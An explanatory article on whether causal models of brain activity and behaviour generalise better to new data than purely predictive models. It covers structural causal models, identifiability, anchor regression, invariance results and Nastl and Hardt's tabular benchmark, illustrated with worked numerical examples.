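# Do causal models of brain and behaviour generalise better than purely predictive ones?

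## Causal models, predictive models and changes in the data

A causal model of a brain describes which regions drive which others, and what would happen to the rest if someone silenced one of them. A predictive model only has to forecast well. It takes the activity of some neurons, or the picture on a screen, and computes the activity or behaviour that usually goes with it. Researchers judge it by its error on new recordings. Both kinds of model can perform worse when the new recordings differ systematically from those used to build them. Statisticians call this difference a distribution shift and the new data "out of distribution". Many neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers expect causal models to cope better with these shifts, because the influences inside a system tend to be more stable than the correlations observed in it. Whether they do cope better depends a good deal on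 what "causal model" means and on what has shifted.

### Beer, brains and reaction times

Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, explain the difference between causal and predictive models with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers are randomly assigned to drink beer with or without alcohol. The experimenters use a scanner to record activity in several brain regions and time how quickly each volunteer reacts to a cue. Alcohol changes brain activity, which in turn changes reaction time.

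A purely predictive model of this experiment is fitted to minimise prediction error on the records, without specifying what would happen under an intervention. Weichwald and Peters imagine a statistically perfect one that gives the exact probability of each reaction time for Kim, a visitor to the laboratory, based on Kim's beer consumption and brain scan. But this model doesn't help in deciding where in the brain to release a drug that would counteract the alcohol. It describes only which variables tend to occur together, and the drug would change one of them without the circumstances that normally accompany that change. The model does correctly predict the effect of serving or withholding alcohol, because alcohol was assigned at random and its link to reaction time in the records is therefore already causal.

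A structural causal model is a list of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. For the beer experiment:

activity := f(alcohol, noise)

reaction time := g(activity, further noise)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. An intervention is an outside action that sets or changes a variable, such as using a stimulator to hold a region's activity at a chosen level. To work out the effect of this stimulation, one replaces that region's equation with the chosen level and leaves the other equations unchanged. The equations therefore describe observational data, recorded from an undisturbed system, and also give a separate prediction for each possible intervention.

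A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other. For example, alcohol is a confounder if it slows activity in two unconnected brain regions. Activity in the two regions will then correlate across volunteers, so a predictive model can use either region to predict the other, but stimulating one would not affect the other. The experimenters know how much each volunteer drank and can adjust for it, but they cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded, such as a bad night's sleep.

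Good prediction and correct causes can come apart even without a confounder. In another of Weichwald and Peters's examples, a signal X₁ drives the target Y, and Y in turn drives a signal X₂:

Y := X₁ + noise

X₂ := 10 · Y + noise

If Y is reaction time, X₂ might be the brain's response to having pressed the button. When X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, predicting Y from its cause X₁ leaves an error variance of 1, while predicting it from its effect X₂ leaves about 0.01. A model fitted only to minimise error will therefore rely almost entirely on X₂, even though manipulating X₂ would not change Y. An input that is an effect of the target, as a symptom is an effect of a disease, is called an anti-causal feature.

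### Opposite arrows, identical data

Longer recordings do not by themselves reveal the causes. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the activity of two brain regions, measured from their average levels, and let N₁ and N₂ be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Weichwald and Peters compare two models which, cut down to these two variables, look like this:

Model A: Z₂ := N₂ and Z₁ := Z₂ + N₁

Model B: Z₁ := √2 · N₁ and Z₂ := ½ · Z₁ + N₂/√2

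In model A, region 2 drives region 1, and in model B, region 1 drives region 2. In both models, Z₁ has variance 2, Z₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Because the means are zero and the noise is Gaussian, the two models have the same joint distribution, so no recording of the undisturbed brain could be evidence for one over the other. For example, on trials where Z₁ happens to be 3, both predict an average of 1.5 for Z₂.

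If a stimulator holds Z₁ at 3, the average of Z₂ stays at 0 in model A, where the equation for Z₂ does not contain Z₁, but goes to 1.5 in model B. One stimulation experiment can therefore distinguish the two models, while recording alone cannot, however long it lasts. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data could, in principle, single out one model among its rivals. Given only recordings, model-fitting software scores A and B exactly the same, and which one it returns may depend on its starting values or numerical precision. A third candidate is a model in which a hidden region drives both regions, in which case stimulating either one would not change the other.

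This does not depend on the chosen numbers. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) explains that with two variables and no restriction on the equations, an arrow in either direction can reproduce the data. Determining the direction therefore requires an extra assumption or an experiment.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, give an example with two brain areas, A and B, that are active together on 75% of trials and silent together on the rest. In a feedforward circuit, outside input switches on A on 75% of trials, and A switches on B. In a recurrent circuit, each area independently receives outside input on half of the trials and switches on the other, so both stay silent only on the quarter of trials when neither receives input. An observer would see the same activity in both circuits, but if an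 experimenter silences B, A remains active on 75% of trials in the feedforward circuit and on only 50% in the recurrent one.

A good forecast score is therefore weak evidence that a model's wiring is correct. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (2026) calls predictive accuracy necessary but not sufficient, since models that forecast equally well may contain different feedback loops and causal pathways. But if nobody stimulates the two regions and nothing else about them changes, models A and B will keep forecasting equally well, even if one has an arrow wrong.

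### From the car throttle to the brain

The claim that causal relations outlast other relations comes from economics. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, asked why simple formulas that fitted economic data well often failed on new data. He used a car as an analogy. On a flat, dry road, one can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on throttle pressure, and the resulting curve may be all one needs to drive at a given speed. But the curve does not explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, hold for each part whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo called such durable relations autonomous, a term taken from a 1938 paper by Ragnar Frisch.

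Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to a class of changes. A relation is more autonomous if it would still hold in a wider range of altered economies. Haavelmo distinguished this from how long a relation lasts, which depends on the changes that actually occur. A curve relating a car's throttle to its speed can stay accurate for years if the car is kept in good repair and the roads stay flat. So a purely predictive model may well stay accurate through a mild shift, and this would not contradict Haavelmo. According to Kawalec, Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causal models, credits Haavelmo with first treating structural equations as "hypothetical experiments" rather than as statistical relations. Causal models now apply this idea by deleting an equation to represent an intervention.

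Machine-learning researchers have put the claim more strongly. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) rank types of model by what they can do. Statistical models predict well only while conditions stay the same, whereas structural causal models and physical models also predict under shifts and interventions. They give the example of storks, whose numbers predict birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although changing the stork population would not change the number of births. They assume that the causal model is correct, and put a question mark against whether such a model can be learned from data.

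Weichwald and Peters write that in neuroscience causal models "may generalise better than non-causal models", provided that the mechanism behind the target stays the same in the new subjects or sessions. Their small trial on electrical recordings from the scalp gave mildly positive results. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) are more guarded in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One of these is to simulate an animal's brain and body from recordings. They list causal models as an optional feature that might set such simulations apart from conventional AI, and write that these models "could have a larger range of stability and out-of-distribution validity". They add that the broader premise, that such constraints steer a system towards safe behaviour, will need careful examination.

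In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) describe a general sentiment that causal methods carry over to new settings better than "kitchen-sink model fitting". They accept that the idea may be sound in theory, but doubt whether real data meet the theory's assumptions.

### Four kinds of change

A relation is autonomous only with respect to some class of changes, so a test of whether causal models generalise better has to specify the change. Studies of brain and behaviour use four quite different changes.

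Researchers may fit a model to one population and apply it to a new one, such as other people, another hospital, or the same people on a later day. In the beer experiment, alcohol might affect the new people's brains differently, while brain activity still affects reaction time in the same way. Weichwald and Peters treat each such setting, or environment, as the result of interventions with unknown targets.

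New stimuli change the brain's input but not the brain itself. Because the experimenter chooses the stimulus, the direction of causation is known, and the puzzle of models A and B does not arise. The fitted function may still fail for stimuli unlike those used to fit it, but purely predictive models sometimes generalise to such stimuli. *VIBE* (2025) describes a network that predicts brain-scanner responses to films. On out-of-distribution films, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the recorded responses, against 0.09 for a simple linear baseline, and its lead over the baseline was as large as on familiar material.

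Perturbing the brain itself is the change that distinguishes model A from model B. An implanted electrode can set a region's activity regardless of what normally drives it. In animals, optogenetics can do the same by using light to control neurons that carry light-sensitive channels. But real perturbations are often messier than deleting one equation. Stimulation through the skull acts broadly, and Weichwald and Peters do not count it as an intervention on any specific part of a causal model.

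New tasks or incentives may change the mechanism that produces the behaviour. If experimenters begin to pay volunteers for speed, the same activity in the recorded regions may go with a faster reaction, and then even a model with the right causes needs a new equation for reaction time. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt to a new policy and so change the relations its designers relied on. Weichwald and Peters think cognitive mechanisms are more stable than this suggests, because they do not change arbitrarily quickly, but they expect moderate changes as people learn and as children grow up.

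### Three things called a causal model

The term "causal model" is just as loose. In Nastl and Hardt's study, it means a causal predictor, which uses only the direct causes of the target as inputs, or the nearest approximation that current knowledge allows. The researchers train it with ordinary learning methods and leave out all other features. To predict who has diabetes, for example, they start with 25 features of each person and keep four that almost certainly affect the risk, including education and past smoking. They exclude high blood pressure because diabetes raises the risk of it. They compare this predictor with one that uses all 25 features.

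Sourmpis and colleagues test a mechanistic model, one whose structure is constrained by known anatomy, physiology or theory. They fit networks of simulated neurons to recordings of mouse cortex. In the constrained network, each neuron must either excite or inhibit all its targets, and inhibitory neurons may connect only within their own area. The comparison is a generic network without these rules. They fit both networks only to unperturbed trials, then test whether each predicts what happens when light silences an area.

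An intervention-trained model gets its name from its data: researchers fit it to a system that they deliberately perturbed. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, show why the data matter. In simplified form, they write the rate of change of a brain state x as

f(x) + b · u

where u is the strength of the stimulation and b is how strongly this particular brain responds to it. In passive recordings u is zero and b drops out, so two people with different values of b can produce identical recordings and still respond differently to treatment. García Alanis and colleagues accordingly compare two otherwise identical networks in a simulation, one trained on passive trajectories and the other on stimulated ones. Mineault and colleagues also have intervention data in mind: their example of the causal approach is a project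 to stimulate all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and measure what follows.

One model can belong to more than one of these types, but a result for one type does not carry over to the others, because they fail for different reasons. A causal predictor does badly if the table lacks an important cause, or if the discarded symptoms stay informative in the new hospital. Neither problem is evidence about whether wiring rules help a network predict the effect of silencing an area. A mechanistic model fitted to passive recordings can have the right wiring rules but the wrong value of b, because b cannot be determined from those recordings. An intervention-trained network may predict the response to familiar stimulation without containing a correct account of the wiring, and it may then fail when the pulse is stronger or delivered somewhere else.

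## Why a model built on causes should survive a change, and when it does not

The theoretical case for causal models is clearest for the causal predictor. Under certain conditions, its worst-case error is provably no larger than any other predictor's. But new data are rarely the worst case, and the conditions are hard to meet with brain recordings.

### From an intact equation to a worst-case guarantee

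Suppose the target Y is a volunteer's reaction time, with the equation

Y := f(direct causes) + noise

where the noise is independent of the causes. Now someone intervenes on other variables, for example by stimulating a brain region that drives the response, which leaves the equation for Y as it was. Among trials in which the direct causes have the same values, Y therefore has the same distribution before and after the intervention. This is the property called invariance. A predictor that has learned f is wrong only by the noise, and the noise has not changed, so its average squared error stays the same too.

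Other predictors lack this protection. Let f be linear with coefficients β, and let an experimenter hold all the inputs at chosen values x. A linear predictor with coefficients b then has an expected squared error of

((β − b) · x)² + variance of the noise

If b equals β, the first term is zero. If even one coefficient differs, some choice of x makes the first term as large as one likes. So the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write this as a minimax formula:

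b_causal = argmin_b max_{F ∈ 𝓕} E_F[(Y − X · b)²]

X denotes the inputs, E_F is the average over data from distribution F, and 𝓕 is the set of all distributions that interventions on the inputs can produce. The formula picks the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error across 𝓕. If 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, the same formula gives ordinary least squares, the standard purely predictive fit. The causal and predictive solutions therefore solve the same problem for different sets of changes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, likewise treats causality as a kind of risk minimisation with its own notion of robustness.

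### A worked example

The guarantee does not imply that the causal predictor does better after any particular change. Take the chain from the previous section, in which X₁ drives Y and Y drives X₂, but let the strength of the second link vary:

Y := X₁ + noise

X₂ := g · Y + noise

X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, and the training data come from a setting with g = 1. Least squares on both inputs gives the predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2, with an error of 0.5. The causal predictor is X₁, with an error of 1.

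In a new setting g may be different, perhaps because the electrode that records X₂ has moved. The causal predictor does not use X₂, so its error stays at 1. Substituting the equations into Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 and taking the variance gives the error of the all-inputs predictor:

(g² − 3g + 3)/2

| g in the new setting | All inputs, trained at g = 1 | Causal predictor | Best predictor for that g |
|---|---|---|---|
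| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two predictors have equal error when g is about 0.38 or 2.62. Between these values the all-inputs predictor is better, even though it relies on an effect of the target. The link from Y to X₂ can therefore lose more than half its strength, or more than double, before the causal predictor becomes better. A moderate increase in g even reduces the all-inputs predictor's error, because X₂ then reflects Y more clearly. As g moves further outside this range, the all-inputs predictor's error grows without limit.

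The kind of change matters as well as its size. If a stimulator holds X₂ at a fixed value c, X₂ no longer contains any information about Y. The all-inputs predictor then has an error of 1.25 + c²/4, which is above the causal predictor's error of 1 even when c is zero, the signal's ordinary average. So in this example the causal predictor is more accurate whenever an intervention cuts the link from Y to X₂, and less accurate when the link only gets somewhat weaker or stronger. Silencing a brain area cuts the link, while a new recording day is more likely to change its strength somewhat.

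Nastl and Hardt reached a similar conclusion from synthetic data, where causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift. In all sixteen of their real prediction tasks, models that used every available feature did better than models that used only causal ones.

### What fails without each condition

A large shift is only one of the conditions for applying the minimax result to a new domain. Nastl and Hardt note that one must also assume that the inputs include every direct cause of the target and that the target's own mechanism has not changed.

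To see what happens when a cause is missing, suppose that nobody records a volunteer's arousal, H, which raises the activity X₁ of a brain region and also affects the target directly:

X₁ := H + noise

Y := X₁ + H + noise

with H and both noise terms again of variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1.5, although the true effect of X₁ is 1, because X₁ partly stands in for the missing H. On the training data this predictor has an error of 1.5. If a stimulator then holds X₁ at x, arousal no longer influences X₁, and the error becomes 2 + x²/4. The predictor's only input is a genuine direct cause of the target, and its worst-case error is still unlimited.

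Recording a cause badly can be as harmful as not recording it. In the worked example with g still at 1, if new equipment adds independent noise of variance 1 to both recorded signals, the causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 2. The all-inputs predictor's error rises only from 0.5 to 1, because it averages the two noisy signals. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that if 𝓕 contains all such measurement errors up to a given size, the minimax solution is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. So a purely predictive method has the worst-case guarantee for this class of change.

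A change in the target's own mechanism can hurt the causal predictor more than its rival. Suppose the first equation becomes Y := a · X₁ + noise, while g stays at 1. The errors are then

causal predictor: 1 + (a − 1)²

all inputs: 0.5 + (a − 1)²/4

These come to 2 and 0.75 at a = 0, where X₁ no longer affects the target, and the all-inputs predictor is better at every value of a. This is because X₂ depends on the actual value of Y, however Y came about. Similarly, a symptom can remain a good sign of a disease after its causes have changed.

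The need for a large shift is also in some tension with the need to know f. The guarantee assumes that the researcher has the correct f for all inputs, but a large intervention can push the inputs far outside the range of the training data. A linear fit still works there if the true relation is linear, but neurons saturate, so a function learned from weak activity may be badly wrong for strong activity.

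### Stable inputs that are not causes

Direct causes are not the only inputs with a stable relation to the target. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example based on skin cancer. Two causes, X₁ and X₂, affect the disease Y, which produces two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ := Y + noise

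X₄ := Y + noise

All the variances are 1. In a new population the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each gain a constant t, while the equation for X₄ stays the same. Predictors trained on the old population then have these errors in the new one:

| Inputs | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ (the causes) | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 + t²/9 |

The set X₁, X₂, X₄ is invariant even though X₄ is an effect of the disease, and its error is half that of the causal predictor at every t. Using all four inputs is more accurate still until t reaches about 1.22, and still beats using the two causes alone until about 2.45. An input is safe here if the shift leaves its relation to the target intact, and being a cause is one way to meet that condition.

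It is hard to know in advance which relations a shift will leave intact. Suppose the training data come from two populations that differ only in X₁. Then all eight sets of inputs that include X₁ look invariant, including the full set, which fails badly when t is large. Invariant causal prediction, a method for finding causes described in a later section, keeps only the inputs shared by every set that looks invariant. Here, the only such input is X₁. It is a true cause, but a model that uses X₁ without X₂ has an error that grows with the square of t.

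Researchers with incomplete causal knowledge can sometimes still bound the error. A quantity in a new setting is "transportable" if the old data and the known causal structure determine it uniquely. Often they don't, because several causal models fit the old data and imply different errors in the new setting. Partial transportability, which Kostin and colleagues cite among recent relaxations of the theory, extends worst-case guarantees to such cases. In the worked example, if all we know about the new setting is that g lies between 0 and 2, the error of the all-inputs predictor may be anywhere from 0.375 to 1.5, while the causal predictor's error is exactly 1. Choosing by the upper bound therefore favours the causal predictor, which is the worse choice if g turns out to be above 0.38.

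### Anchor regression as a compromise

Rothenhäusler and colleagues think that exact invariance is usually too cautious, because real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large. Their method, anchor regression, makes the amount of caution adjustable. It needs an "anchor", a variable from outside the system that makes the training data vary, such as the laboratory or the recording day. Let r = Y − X · b be the prediction error, and let r_A be the part of r that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. With recording days as the anchor, r_A is just the average error on each day. The method chooses

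b(γ) = argmin_b E[(r − r_A)²] + γ · E[r_A²]

At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalises errors that differ systematically from day to day. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. If the anchor affects the target only through the inputs, and the other standard assumptions of instrumental variables regression hold, this limit is the causal predictor.

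The worked example shows the compromise in numbers. Keep g at 1, and suppose the training data come equally from two days, with X₂ shifted up by 1 on one day and down by 1 on the other. Anchor regression then gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X₁ the rest. The errors on a new day depend on how far X₂ has shifted:

| Shift in X₂ on the new day | Least squares (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 8) | Causal predictor |
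|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 1.82 | 1 |

With γ = 8, the predictor is somewhat less accurate on days like those in training but predicts well under a shift three times as large. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, each γ of 1 or more minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to a corresponding strength. This holds even if the anchor also affects the target directly or acts on hidden confounders, although the method then no longer recovers the causal coefficients.

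The protection covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. For example, an anchor that encodes recording days does not protect against a change of species. The analyst must also choose γ, which amounts to guessing how large future shifts will be.

### When a few labelled samples exist

Researchers can often collect a few samples from the new setting, with the target measured, instead of guessing what that setting will be like. For example, a laboratory that moves a decoder to a new animal can usually record some trials from that animal first. The aim is then to predict well in this one setting, and protecting the model against every possible setting may make it less accurate there.

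Kostin and colleagues study how much causal knowledge adds in this situation, for linear regression. The researcher has plenty of data from the old setting, n labelled samples from the new one, and a list of M candidate sets of inputs that might be invariant. Each set gives one predictor, trained on the old data. If the best candidate is accurate, then picking it out reliably requires its error in the new setting to be lower than that of its rivals by at least about

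log(M)/n

With such a gap, the procedure performs as well as the best candidate. It also never does much worse than a regression on the new samples alone. It first drops every candidate too far from that regression. Then it averages the rest, drops those far from the average, and repeats. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new samples can require a much larger gap, of order 1/√n. With 100 samples, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the required gap is 0.1 rather than 0.01.

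The theorem also assumes that the inputs in the new setting are not too different from those in the old one. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with two candidates, no algorithm can reliably take advantage of the better one using fewer than about 1/gap samples, so the dependence on the gap is unavoidable in that case. It is not yet known whether the factor log(M) is necessary for longer lists.

In the skin-cancer example, the all-inputs predictor has a higher error than the predictor that uses only the invariant set X₁, X₂, X₄, by an amount that depends on the shift. The difference is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.02 at t = 1.3. Telling the two predictors apart at t = 1.3 therefore takes about forty times as many samples, but choosing the wrong one also adds little error.

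Simulations of this example suggest that causal knowledge is most useful for medium shifts. Kostin and colleagues ran the procedure with four and eight labelled samples, using candidate lists based on full, partial or no causal knowledge. For small shifts, all three lists led to the all-inputs predictor. For medium shifts and four samples, the procedure did worse than the invariant predictor, and the gap was larger with longer lists. For large shifts, a few labelled samples could replace knowledge of the causes, since even the list with no causal knowledge, which contained every subset of the inputs, led to the best invariant set.

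One of their tests of the procedure on real data used a "light tunnel", a laboratory device with a light source, polarisers and sensors whose causal structure is known. They trained on three environments of 10,000 samples each and predicted one sensor's reading after an intervention that caused a strong shift. The predictor that used all inputs and only the data from those environments had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The new procedure reached a low error with few labelled samples. The theory predicts this ordering for a strong intervention.

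A second test used camera images from the same tunnel, with 21 candidate predictors built on the features of a pretrained vision network. The three training environments were too alike to be informative, and two methods designed to generalise across environments gave almost the same results as an ordinary fit, all with high errors. The procedure still shifted from the best candidate to the fit on new data as the number of samples increased, but simple selection among the candidates sometimes did worse than using the new data alone.

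The third test, on gene activity in human cells, may be closer to neuroscience. Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others after experiments that suppressed particular genes. The invariance test rejected every set of inputs, which they attribute to the many unobserved genes and possibly to nonlinear relations. They had to use all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates, so the candidate list contained no causal knowledge. Brain recordings also cover a small part of a large, densely connected system, so the same problem probably arises there.

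### Must a robust agent have learned the causes?

All these results assume causal knowledge and show what it is useful for. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best achievable one. The agent is told what shift has occurred but cannot practise in the new conditions. The shifts include every "local" intervention, which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for instance by fixing it or adding a constant. They also include every mixture, in which one intervention happens with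 probability q and another otherwise.

The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on which of two levers, 0 or 1, an animal will press, and wins 1 if it is right. With a certain brain region silenced, the animal presses lever 0 on 80% of trials. Now suppose the experimenter silences the region and, with probability 1 − q, also forces the animal to press lever 1. The chance of lever 0 is then 0.8q, so an optimal agent bets on lever 0 only if 0.8q is above 0.5, which means q is above 0.625. Somebody who sees only the bets can find this switching point and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the animal's probability of pressing lever 0 under silencing. If the same procedure with the region held active gives a switching point of 0.833, the probability there is 0.6 rather than 0.8, so the region influences the choice.

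Richens and Everitt repeat such steps to recover the full causal graph, with all its probabilities, over every variable that influences the payoff. This works for all but a vanishingly small set of finely tuned environments. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to its regret, and the graph may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions. In 1,000 simulated environments, the recovered models became less accurate as the permitted regret increased.

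The theorem holds under its assumptions, but it requires far more robustness than most studies of brain models test. The agent must cope with interventions on all the relevant variables, including hidden ones and, as with the forced lever press, the target itself. The conclusion need not follow for a narrower set of shifts. In the worked example, the all-inputs predictor keeps its error below 0.9 for every g between 0.5 and 2, yet its two equal weights do not identify which signal is the cause. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

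Low regret is also different from a good worst case. At g = 3 the best predictor has an error of 0.1, while the causal predictor has an error of 1. The causal predictor is safe, but by this theorem's standard it is a poor agent because it ignores the information in X₂. To have low regret at every g, an agent would have to know how X₂ depends on Y and adjust its weights accordingly. So the theorem supports learning the whole causal model, but not discarding everything except the direct causes.

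Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions across all the shifts contain the same information as one. An enormous table listing the right decision for each shift would also contain that information, so the theorem does not establish that a trained network has internal parts corresponding to causes and effects.

The proof also requires that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment. This covers ordinary prediction, but excludes, for example, a device that chooses when to stimulate a brain and must then respond to the result. Richens and Everitt believe this restriction mainly simplifies the proof. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings, and finds that what they need to learn depends on their goals. An optimal agent whose goals concern only the immediate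 outcome does not need to learn how its actions lead from one state to the next.

An algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these shifts only if its training data determine the direction of every relevant causal arrow. Recordings of an undisturbed brain generally cannot do this without further assumptions, whatever the network's architecture, as models A and B in the previous section showed.

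## Prediction for new populations: sixteen tabular tasks and a set of clinical trials

Real populations may rarely differ in the way that favours a causal predictor. Nastl and Hardt found no advantage for causal predictors in sixteen prediction tasks covering health, work, education and voting. The data contain no brain recordings, but a hospital applying a model to patients from elsewhere has much the same problem as a laboratory applying one to new subjects.

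### Sorting the inputs

Each task is a yes-or-no prediction, nearly always about a person, with one population for training and a new one for testing. Models of income are tested on New England after training on the rest of the United States, and models of voting are tested on the South. Models of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, are trained on patients who have spent up to 47 hours in intensive care and tested on those who have stayed longer. None of these differences came from an experimental intervention, so the study tests only one of the four kinds of change, a new population.

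Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by judgement, after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They call an input causal if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" set adds inputs whose effect is plausible but uncertain, or runs in both directions. Obesity is in the wider set for diabetes, because it raises the risk of the disease but insulin treatment can also add weight. The 25 inputs for diabetes divide as follows:

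| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | body mass index, diet, exercise, income |
| Anti-causal | 6 | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, health insurance |
| Other | 2 | state, survey year |

Such a strict rule almost certainly leaves out real causes. In the most extreme case, predicting which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, only five of 7,491 inputs count as causal: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Vital signs appear only in the wider set of 1,445 inputs. The worst-case guarantee requires a predictor to use every direct cause, so it does not cover one that ignores vital signs. The wider set probably contains more of the causes, but it may also include some effects of the target. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that both sets only approximate the true causes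 and that confounders may remain.

### All inputs against the causes

For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including several neural networks, methods designed to withstand distribution shift, and boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They tried 50 settings of each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out people from the training population, so the new population had no influence on the choice. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

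In all sixteen tasks, models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both populations, within the margin of statistical error. The possible gain in accuracy varied widely between tasks. For diabetes, all the scores in the new population, including that of a constant guess of "no diabetes", were between roughly 82% and 84%. For unemployment they were between about 94% and 97%, and for income between about 60% and 80%.

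In seven tasks, the models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the majority answer for everyone. Their low accuracy shows that the recorded causes can be too weak to predict much. It does not show whether causal relations are stable, because a constant guess does not use them.

A model with more inputs has more information, and might win in the new population for that reason alone. Nastl and Hardt therefore also compare the shift gap:

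shift gap = accuracy in the new population − accuracy in the training population

If causal inputs are more robust, their gap should be closer to zero even where their accuracy is lower. But in seven of the sixteen tasks, the gap was significantly smaller with all inputs than with causal inputs alone. Causal inputs had the smaller gap only for hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the majority answer.

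The shift gap is an imperfect measure of robustness, because it also depends on how common the outcome is. Always guessing "no diabetes" is 4.7 percentage points less accurate for other respondents than for white respondents (the training population), because diabetes is more common among the other respondents. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions when they repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with the outcome and the accuracy for people without it. A constant guess scores 50% on this measure however common the outcome is.

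Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reran eight of the sixteen tasks with the same sorting of inputs, and give average accuracies in numbers. For XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, these were:

| Inputs | Training population | New population | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | −11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | −8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | −8.2 |

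Nearly all of the improvement comes from moving to the arguably causal set, and the remaining inputs add only 0.3 points. With three of the five training methods that Reddy and colleagues tried, the arguably causal set did slightly better in the new population than the full set of inputs. Using all the inputs therefore clearly beats using only the few certain causes, but is closer to a tie with using the longer list of possible causes. Nastl and Hardt likewise could not distinguish the shift gap of the arguably causal set from that of the full set in fifteen of their sixteen tasks.

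In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt judged some inputs to be effects of the target. On their own, these anti-causal inputs predicted no better than a constant guess in the training population, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new population. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks. This fits the worked example in the previous section, where an effect of the target remains useful as long as its link to the target does not change too much.

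### Could the sorting be wrong?

Deciding which inputs were causes was a matter of judgement, so a few mistakes might have changed the outcome. Nastl and Hardt checked this by removing causal inputs one at a time and by adding single inputs to the arguably causal set. In fourteen of the tasks, they also drew 500 random subsets of the inputs and looked for any that did significantly better than the full set. They found such subsets in only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in ASSISTments, an online learning tool.

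All the winning subsets in that task omit the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study. Including a true cause therefore made predictions worse in a new population. Nastl and Hardt don't explain why. The mix of skills differs considerably between the roughly 700 training schools and the ten new ones, so the models may have learned poorly how hard the less familiar skills are.

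They also used algorithms to select the causes. Three standard methods of causal discovery, which a later section explains, seldom returned any. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm in four of fourteen, and its extension FCI in one of fourteen. Some of the selected causes were implausible. PC and FCI both selected high blood pressure as the only direct cause of diabetes, although medical research supports the reverse direction. In a preliminary trial on 1,000 people, another algorithm selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. Models trained on the causes selected by algorithms never did better than models trained on the arguably causal set.

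Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory", and conclude that data of this kind are unlikely to meet its assumptions. They gave the first version of their paper a blunter title, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*, and advised practitioners that they "might as well train the best possible model on all available features". In the later version, they made the title a question and limited the advice in the discussion to the data sets studied.

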